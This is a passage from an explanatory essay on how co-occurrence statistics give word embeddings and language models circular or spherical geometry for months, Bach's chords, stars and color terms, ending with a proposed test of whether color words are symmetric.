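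US states are a closer parallel to color words because both are unevenly spaced. The formulas for evenly spaced words do not apply, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors numerically from a matrix in which co-occurrence depends only on distance on the map. The leading eigenvectors changed slowly across the country, for instance from one coast to the other. Similar patterns appeared in word vectors, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma. This evidence is weaker than that for months because the researchers set the two constants of the distance formula by eye and judged the match from maps. They also left out the first pattern in Gemma because it separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

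The simplest version of the theory assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but about half the eigenvalues of the Wikipedia matrix are negative. A corrected version allows for them, but the researchers fitted their curves with the simpler one. They say this is why the simpler version usually predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly but not their absolute sizes.

The theory also may not hold for larger networks. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) compared small linear and nonlinear networks in experiments with artificial data. The two kinds arranged their features alike in two or three dimensions, but with more dimensions, such as eight, the nonlinear networks departed from the linear pattern. Language models are nonlinear and have thousands of dimensions, so the agreement found in Gemma does not follow from the theory.

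### Deleting every pair of months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from how often months occur near other months. They set every month–month entry in the Wikipedia matrix to zero, the value for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and then calculated vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely resembled the deleted entries.

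The information survives in other words. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* does the opposite. To model this, the researchers gave each seasonal word i a time of year tᵢ when people use it most:

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here g is highest at zero and decreases on both sides. Two words occur together more often than chance if their seasons overlap, and the overlap depends only on the time between their peaks. Translation symmetry therefore follows from the seasons and doesn't have to be assumed separately. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting the month pairs changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words the deletion hardly affects the leading eigenvectors.

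The number of dimensions matters too. Vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry of the matrix could also reproduce the deletions. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the vectors can capture only broad patterns, such as the seasons.

In a smaller test, Karkada and colleagues recovered the circle from only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again without the month pairs. The number words from *one* to *seventeen* did not put the months in order. The researchers had chosen the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors pointed toward one part of the year, which favored words that would rebuild the circle. Adding more words chosen at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, though more slowly.

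Word analogies similarly survive the deletion of sentences that contain both words of a pair such as *king* and *queen*. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains analogies with the same kind of matrix, but for words that differ in yes-or-no attributes instead of positions on a scale.

### The word "May"

*May* distorts the circle of months in static embeddings because it is usually a verb. Suppose the month occurs near *April* three times as often as chance predicts, but only one in six uses of *may* refers to the month and the other five occur near *April* at the chance rate. The ratio for the word as a whole is (3 + 5)/6 = 1.33, and the entry in M* falls from 1 to 0.29.

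Karkada and colleagues therefore left *May* out when they calculated the principal components of their static vectors. In Gemma, *May* stayed out of place through all the layers when the model received only the name of a month, but the distortion faded from layer to layer when the name followed "The month of the year is".

*Orange* and *violet* are ambiguous in the same way. The theory does not explain how a language model uses context to separate a word's meanings, which Karkada and colleagues list as a limitation.

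### Symmetries other than a circle

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result from circular symmetry to many others. Its theorem uses three ideas from algebra.

A group is a set of moves in which combining any two gives another move in the set, one move does nothing, and every move can be undone by a move in the set. For the months, the moves are "go forward 0, 1, 2, … or 11 months". A group action applies the moves consistently to a set of objects. For example, "go forward three months" takes January to April, and making that move twice has the same effect as going forward six months.

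A representation assigns a matrix to each move, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two moves. It is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller, independent representations. For example, "go forward one month" could become a 30° rotation of a plane, which is irreducible when the coordinates are real numbers. A 4 × 4 matrix that rotates one pair of coordinates by 30° and another pair by 60° is reducible, because it acts on each pair separately.

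The theorem applies when no move in the group changes the co-occurrence of any two words:

M*(g·x, g·y) = M*(x, y) for every move g and all words x and y

In its basic form, it also requires that exactly one move leads from any word to any other. The coordinates of the word vectors are then entries of the matrices in the group's irreducible representations, each multiplied by

√(λd/n)

where n is the number of words, d is the size of the matrix and λ is an eigenvalue calculated from the word counts. A word's matrix is the one for the move that leads to it from a chosen starting word. In the six-hue example, the matrices are rotations of a plane, and each column contains the cosine and sine of an angle. With λ = 1.3, d = 2 and n = 6, the factor is 0.66, the same radius as before. The group determines which coordinates are possible, and the text determines which of them are largest.

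Some structures in word vectors do not require this kind of symmetry. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same eigenvector analysis to concepts on a tree, where words co-occur less often the farther apart their branches are.

### Months and Bach's chords

Storan and colleagues first repeated the test on months with a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, 17 million tokens. They replaced each entry in the month table with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart. These averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the table (R² = 0.87), so the symmetry is approximate. The two largest eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59, which makes the loop about 17% longer than it is wide.

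They counted *may* only when a number or another month appeared nearby, which kept 16% of its occurrences. This raised the average cosine similarity between each month's predicted and actual vectors from 0.90 to 0.96. With shuffled month names, the average was 0.35.

Their second test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition shifts every note by the same interval, and inversion turns a chord upside down, which makes major chords minor and minor chords major. Unlike with months, the order of these moves matters, so the theory of Karkada and colleagues doesn't cover this case. Averaging all entries that the moves make equivalent kept 82.2% of the variation in the chord table (R² = 0.822). Using transposition alone kept 83.0%, so adding inversion lost only 0.8 percentage points.

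A table can get a fairly high score for uninteresting reasons, such as chords often occurring near themselves. Storan and colleagues therefore relabeled the chords at random 2,000 times, which keeps each chord's co-occurrence with itself on the diagonal. None of the relabeled tables scored close to 0.822. Symmetry also helped with prediction, as a symmetric table based on 12 chorales predicted the chord vectors of other chorales about as well as an unrestricted table based on 50.

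The main circle in the chord vectors was the circle of fifths from music theory, where the chords closest together are a fifth (seven semitones) apart. Moving up one semitone was a turn of 150°, so the circle did not follow the order of the piano keys. As in the invented case where *red* lands on *green*, the symmetry allows several circles, and the counts favor one that does not put nearest neighbors side by side.

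### Stars and constellations

The third test began with evidence that language models represent where objects lie in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", with 188 stars, constellations and other objects in place of X. They fitted a linear map from the models' leading principal components to positions on the celestial sphere, leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position. In six of the models, the best layers accounted for 65% to 85% of the variation, with a median error of 12° to 21°. The structure was much weaker with prompts about other topics, such as an object's age or brightness. They asked whether co-occurrence in text could explain the structure.

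If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, Storan and colleagues' theorem predicts spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterparts of sine and cosine waves. The three slowest-varying harmonics give each object its position on a sphere, and the next five add ripples. Storan and colleagues found this sequence in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the angle between objects accounted for 49% of the variation in the similarities between their vectors, well below the 87% for the month table.

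They then looked for the same structure in text. In four old stargazing guides totaling 131,000 tokens, the names of objects close together in the sky tended to occur together, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.45. In the much larger sample of 17 million tokens from Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.01, partly because star names such as *Peacock* and *Mimosa* usually refer to something else there.

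Vectors calculated from the guides had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for Mistral. Some structure in the vectors was expected, because the researchers had selected the four guides from 24 astronomy books for having co-occurrences that tracked positions in the sky. The result shows that such texts exist, but not that the models learned the sphere from them.

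In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would bring the vectors up to Mistral's level, and a large model's training text could plausibly include that much. But that text may also contain star coordinates, much as web pages contain hex codes for colors. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that the models could state many coordinates far more precisely than the sphere in their hidden states encodes them. They doubt that the sphere merely reproduces those numbers, because their prompts never mention coordinates. Training a model on text without coordinates would settle whether the sphere depends on them, but neither study did this.

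## Whether color words meet the symmetry condition

No published study appears to have counted how often color words occur near each other in text and checked whether the counts depend only on how far apart the hues are. Karkada and colleagues did not test color, and they extend their theory to it by assuming that simple word statistics produce its geometry too. Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because those words clearly have a symmetry, and they expect many other families of words to lack one. Huh and colleagues came closest to a test on color, but they counted neighboring pixels in photographs, not words.

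The general reason to expect symmetry is also weaker for hue than for the calendar. Karkada and colleagues argue that no point on a scale should stand out from the others unless some other feature strongly distinguishes it. Lightness is such a feature for hues, since yellow is light and blue is dark.

### Groups that could act on color terms

The simplest candidate for the symmetry group consists of the shifts that move all six hue words the same number of places around the circle, from 0 to 5. For any two hue words, exactly one shift moves the first to the second, as the basic theorem requires. Whether the word counts stay the same after a shift depends on the text.

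Nothing fixes the number of hue words at six, and adding a word changes which pairs must have equal values. In the invented table from the last section, *green* and *blue* are neighbors with a value of 0.6, while *red* and *yellow* are two places apart with a value of 0.2. If *teal* is added between *green* and *blue*, they are also two places apart, so a symmetric table of seven words would have the same value for both pairs. The same text can't make both the six-word and seven-word tables symmetric. The calendar always has twelve months, but English has no official list of hues, and Russian has an extra basic word between green and dark blue.

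The table could also be symmetric under reflections, such as the one that leaves *red* and *green* in place and swaps *orange* with *purple* and *yellow* with *blue*. Any table that is symmetric under shifts is also symmetric under reflections, because the entry for a pair of colors, such as *red* and *blue*, is the same in either order. A table that is symmetric under only some of the reflections may not be symmetric under shifts, and it need not give a circle.

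Continuous rotation avoids the problem of the list because it acts on the underlying circle, so turning *red* by 30° doesn't have to lead to a hue with a common name. Each word gets a measured hue angle, and symmetry means that co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two words. But the result depends on which color space the angles come from. Screen blue and magenta are 60° apart in HSV and 22° apart in CIELAB, so the same co-occurrence counts could look symmetric in one space and uneven in the other.

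No rotation of hue can carry every basic color term to every other. Gray, black and white lie on the axis, so they stay where they are. *Red* can't become *pink*, which is lighter, and *orange* can't become *brown*, which is darker. The theorems of Storan and colleagues require at least one move from any word to any other, so they don't cover the eleven terms as a set. (The group of all possible rearrangements does contain such moves. But a table that stayed the same under all of them would have the same value for every pair, and no color would be closer to one color than to another.)

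Adding *gray* gives a testable prediction. A rotation that takes *red* to *green* leaves *gray* unchanged, so *gray* would have to occur near every hue word equally often, relative to chance. The same goes for *black* and *white*. Fixed phrases such as "red, white and blue" and "black and blue" make an exact match unlikely.

### How much asymmetry a loop can hide

A visible loop is weak evidence that the counts are symmetric. We can see why by changing one value in the invented six-word table. We raise the value for *red* and *green*, as if people often wrote about red and green apples, and keep the others the same. The last column gives the share of the variation among the 15 pairs that depends only on how many places apart the words are.

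| Red–green value | Co-occurrence relative to chance | Two largest eigenvalues | Red–green distance on the map | Explained by hue separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (symmetric) | 1.11 | 1.30 and 1.30 | 1.32 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 1.50 | 1.30 and 1.12 | 1.10 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 2.08 | 1.30 and 0.97 | 0.90 | 68% |

The sine wave is zero at both *red* and *green*, so the change doesn't affect it and its eigenvalue stays at 1.30. The cosine wave peaks at *red* and has its trough at *green*, so a larger value for that pair lowers its eigenvalue. With a red–green value of 0.4, the circle becomes roughly an ellipse whose spread along the red–green direction is √(1.12/1.30) ≈ 0.93 of its spread across it, a difference few people would notice on a plot.

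With a value of 0.7, *red* occurs near *green* more often than near *orange*. The six words still form a closed loop in the correct order, because *red* and *green* keep their different relations to the other four words. A loop's roundness is a poor guide to how symmetric the counts are. This loop is only about 15% longer than it is wide, even though hue separation explains just 68% of the variation, compared with 87% for the months.

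Group theory explains the split. Shifting every word one place no longer leaves the altered table unchanged, but two reflections and the half turn made by combining them still do. These remaining symmetries can move *red* only to *green*, and they don't require any two eigenvalues to be equal.

### Color names and rotated codes

Patel and Pavlick (2022) also rotated colors, though in a different sense. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, they tested whether text-only models could learn to connect color names with RGB codes from a few dozen examples. The models were four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion.

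The dataset contained 367 color names with their codes. In the harder test, the prompt gave the six primary and secondary colors and 57 others from one region of RGB space, such as the reds. The model then had to name colors from elsewhere, such as the blues. In the easier test, the examples were six fixed colors and 64 chosen at random.

Many web pages list color names with their codes, so a model could have memorized the answers. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick also rotated all the codes around a fixed axis by 90°, 180° or 270°. Each name then had the wrong code, but the distances between the names' codes stayed the same. In another version, they shuffled the names among the codes, which did not preserve those distances. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy.

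| Test | Original codes | Rotated codes | Shuffled codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| new region, first answer | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| new region, any of three answers | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| random colors, first answer | 42% | 41% | 14% |
| random colors, any of three answers | 63% | 62% | 12% |

(The paper's text credits GPT-3 with more than 40% on the first answer when it discusses the new region, but that figure matches the easier test.)

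In the harder test, none of the GPT-2 models got more than 11% of their first answers right. GPT-3's wrong answers were often close to the correct color. The colors it named were on average 96 units from the correct ones in RGB, compared with 175 for color names picked at random.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that memorized pairs can't explain why GPT-3 did equally well after the rotation. This seems right, since *red* no longer had its usual code. GPT-3 also named only 7.3% of the codes correctly when the prompt contained no examples. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) goes further and takes GPT-3's equal performance after the rotation to suggest that the geometry of its color terms nearly matches that of RGB space.

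The scoring makes that second conclusion doubtful. An answer counted as correct if it was any part of the right name, so "blue" was correct for "navy blue". Navy blue, at (0, 0, 128), is 127 units from pure blue, which was always among the examples and is closer than any other pure hue among them. A program with no information about how color words relate could find the nearest code and copy its name. It would get this item right with the original and rotated codes, and would usually fail with the shuffled ones.

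When Patel and Pavlick required the exact name, GPT-3 was right 19% of the time with the original codes, 18% to 20% with the rotated ones and 8% with the shuffled ones. GPT-3 couldn't get a name that the prompt left out by copying an example, so this is better evidence that it used relations between words. But guessing among 367 names would be right about 0.3% of the time, so the 8% for shuffled codes suggests that something besides color relations, perhaps test items that also appeared in the prompt, contributed to the scores.

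Even a perfect score with rotated codes would not show whether the color words have translation symmetry. Rotating all the codes together preserves the relations between them, whether or not those relations are symmetric. Similarly, a triangle with three unequal sides keeps its side lengths when someone turns the page, but no partial turn places the triangle on top of itself. Translation symmetry requires the table of relations to stay the same when *red* takes the place of *orange*, *orange* takes the place of *yellow*, and so on.

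### Similarity without symmetry

People may write the names of similar colors near each other more often than the names of dissimilar ones. If so, color words would form a loop because of the shape of color space, whether or not that shape is symmetric.

The six vivid screen colors form a closed loop in hue order in CIELAB, but how many places apart two colors are on the loop explains only about half (51%) of the variation in the 15 distances between pairs. Green and blue are two places apart and 259 units apart, while yellow and cyan, also two places apart, are separated by 112 units. Word vectors that reproduced these distances exactly would still form an ordered loop.

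This explanation needs fewer assumptions than symmetry, and it makes a different prediction. If similarity alone determines the distances between vectors, yellow and blue should be farther apart than red and cyan, because yellow and blue differ more in lightness.

### Blood, sky and other shared contexts

Color words may also get their positions from the things people describe with them. *Red* and *crimson* both occur near *blood*, and *blue* and *azure* both occur near *sky*, even if the two color words in each pair never appear in the same sentence.

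van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, tested this route for associations between colors and adjectives. They subtracted the vector for *cold* from the vector for *hot* and measured how closely each color word pointed in the resulting direction. They did this for nine color words and 17 pairs of opposites, including *ripe* and *unripe*. The results predicted how people rated the same colors. A difference of one standard deviation in the vectors went with 0.68 standard deviations in the ratings of 20 sighted people and 0.46 in those of 12 people blind from birth.

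In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) deleted sentences from the American fiction used as training text and trained the vectors again. Deleting every sentence that contained both a color word and one of the adjectives made no meaningful difference to the associations between them. They also asked 100 students to name things that fit a color and an adjective, such as something red and fast. Deleting the sentences that contained any of the 242 most common answers sharply weakened the associations. They concluded that the vectors learn these associations mainly from words that appear near both the colors and the adjectives.

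The 2021 paper describes no control that deleted an equal number of other sentences, so part of the drop could come from having less text. Both studies also concern links such as the one between *blue* and *cold*, not distances between hues. But they make it likely that a good deal of the color information in word vectors comes indirectly, through third words that connect the two words in a pair.

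Shared contexts can produce a symmetric table, as the seasonal words do for the months. But that derivation assumes that people write about every part of the scale equally often and that all the words cover ranges of the same width. Hue probably meets neither condition, since people need to mention some colors far more often than others, and *green* covers a much wider range of hues than *orange*.

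An invented example shows the effect of the first failure. Suppose each hue word has a relative frequency of 2.5 in passages about things of its own hue, 1.25 in passages about neighboring hues, 0.5 two places away and 0 in passages about the opposite hue. If passages about all six hues are equally common, every pair of neighboring hue words occurs together 1.25 times as often as expected by chance. If passages about red, orange and yellow things are three times as common as passages about the other three hues, the ratio is 1.10 for *red* and *orange* but 1.38 for *green* and *blue*. The symmetry is then lost, even though the contexts still reflect hue.

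### Color categories

A model might also sort colors into groups instead of arranging them in a circle. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) examined the eleven basic color terms in a translation model across 135 languages. The direction along which the terms varied most followed the order in which, according to Berlin and Kay, languages acquire basic color terms, starting with black and white and then red, rather than hue. The rank correlation with that order was 0.91 over ten of the terms, although this direction accounted for only 23.8% of the variation. The next direction separated red, yellow and orange from green and blue.

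The link with Berlin and Kay's order was weaker but still present after correcting for word length. Terms that languages acquire early also tend to be common, and length is only a rough proxy for frequency, so the pattern may partly reflect how often people use each term.

A split into warm and cool colors can't by itself explain a hue loop. Suppose every pair among *red*, *orange* and *yellow* has a value of 0.6, as does every pair among *green*, *blue* and *purple*, while every pair across the two groups has a value of 0.1. After centering, the largest eigenvalue is 1.9, for the difference between the groups, and the other four are 0.4. A map of these words would show two clumps, with the words inside each clump in no particular order. Categories can distort a loop or hide it behind larger patterns, but the order of the hues has to come from finer differences between the words.

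### Texts about the color wheel

Some texts describe the hue circle outright. Art manuals explain which colors are opposite, and schoolbooks list the colors of the rainbow. A model trained on such texts could represent hue as a circle because the texts describe it that way.

These texts do not all affect word counts in the same way. Rainbow lists favor an open line rather than a circle because they run from red to purple or violet. In the list "red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple", the weighting that Karkada and colleagues use gives neighboring words a weight of 16. It gives *red* and *purple* a weight of 12, the lowest of any pair, although the two are neighbors on the hue circle.

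Passages about complementary colors mention opposite colors together. If they raised all three opposite pairs in the invented table from 0.1 to 0.4, the table would stay symmetric. The two largest eigenvalues would both fall from 1.3 to 1.0, so the circle would shrink but stay round. Raising only the value for *red* and *green* would break the symmetry.

A large language model can also learn from what a sentence states, such as that orange lies between red and yellow. A table of word pairs does not record such statements, so this explanation casts more doubt on the symmetry account for large models than for static vectors.

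### The best case for symmetry

The symmetry account doesn't need exact symmetry. The month counts are only approximately symmetric, and the predicted circle still matches the vectors well. Modell and colleagues found that their hue loop fits a circle only loosely, which is roughly what one would expect if the color counts are less symmetric than the month counts.

The account is also more robust than the six-word calculation suggests, because that calculation treats the six words as the entire vocabulary. If thousands of other words, such as *blood* and *lawn*, have typical hues, a few odd pairs like *red* and *green* would hardly matter, just as the circle of months remains when all the month pairs are deleted. In that experiment, the error in the reconstructed circle fell in proportion to 1/√H, where H is the number of helper words, so quadrupling H halved the error.

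Karkada and colleagues also extend the theory to words that have yes-or-no attributes as well as a position on a closed scale. They show that if the attributes and the position affect co-occurrence independently, they occupy separate dimensions and the circle stays intact. Phrases such as "dark green" and "light blue" come close to this independence, because people can combine *dark* and *light* with most hues. Single color words do not, because *brown* is always dark and a dark yellow usually has another name.

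The robustness argument explains why the circle can survive a few exceptional pairs, but it doesn't cover an unevenness that runs through the whole vocabulary. If people write about warm things more often than cool ones, the helper words have the same bias. This seems to be the most serious problem for the account, and measuring it requires counts from real text.

### A decisive test

The test would start with a table of M* for the six hue words, built from the same text and with the same 16-word window as a table for the months. *Orange* needs a filter that keeps only its uses as a color, like the one Storan and colleagues applied to *may*. R² would then measure how much of the variation depends only on hue separation, as in their test on months.

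The calculation should exclude each word's entry with itself, because these entries inflate the score. In the invented table with a red–green value of 0.7, including them would raise R² from 0.68 to 0.86, making the fit look almost as good as the fit for the months.

Six words are also too few for a strong comparison with random relabelings. They can be arranged around a circle in only 60 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/60, or about 0.017, even if the true order fits best. Twelve words can be arranged in almost 20 million ways. Random values would also give an average R² of 0.14 for six words but 0.08 for twelve. A fair comparison would therefore compare the six hue words with six alternate months, such as February, April and so on.

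A longer list of color words, with hue angles from naming experiments, would allow a stronger test. The researcher could fit one curve to co-occurrence as a function of hue angle and another as a function of full CIELAB distance, then see which better predicts the counts in held-out text. Similarly, Storan and colleagues compared several possible symmetries of Bach's chords on held-out chorales. With billions of words of text, almost any departure from symmetry will be statistically significant, so the useful measure is the size of the departure.

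The next step is to repeat the measurement on books about design and paint. The kind of text can matter more than the amount, as it did for star names. Van Paridon and colleagues also got better predictions from fiction than from a web collection about ten times as large. The researcher should choose the books by subject before counting anything, because picking the texts with the most symmetric counts would make the result hard to interpret. Texts by painters and screen designers need separate tables, because red is opposite green on the traditional paint wheel but opposite cyan on a screen.

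Finally, one would delete the passages that describe the color wheel, list the rainbow or give color codes, and train the vectors again. A control version would lose the same number of other sentences that contain color words. The explanations differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | Counts of hue words | After deleting color-wheel passages |
|---|---|---|
| symmetry | hue separation explains about as much as separation does for months | the loop stays, about equally wide in all directions |
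| similarity without symmetry | CIELAB distance predicts them better than hue separation | the loop stays and remains uneven |
| color categories | high within the warm and cool groups, low between them | the groups stay, without a clear order inside them |
| color-wheel texts | hue separation explains much more in design books than elsewhere | the loop weakens more than in the control |

Static vectors take little compute to train, so a small research group could do this part. Extending the result to language models would require training the same model on the full text and on both reduced versions, then comparing the hidden states for the hue words. If the loop remained in the static vectors but weakened in the language model, the model would have learned part of the loop from statements about color that word counts do not capture.
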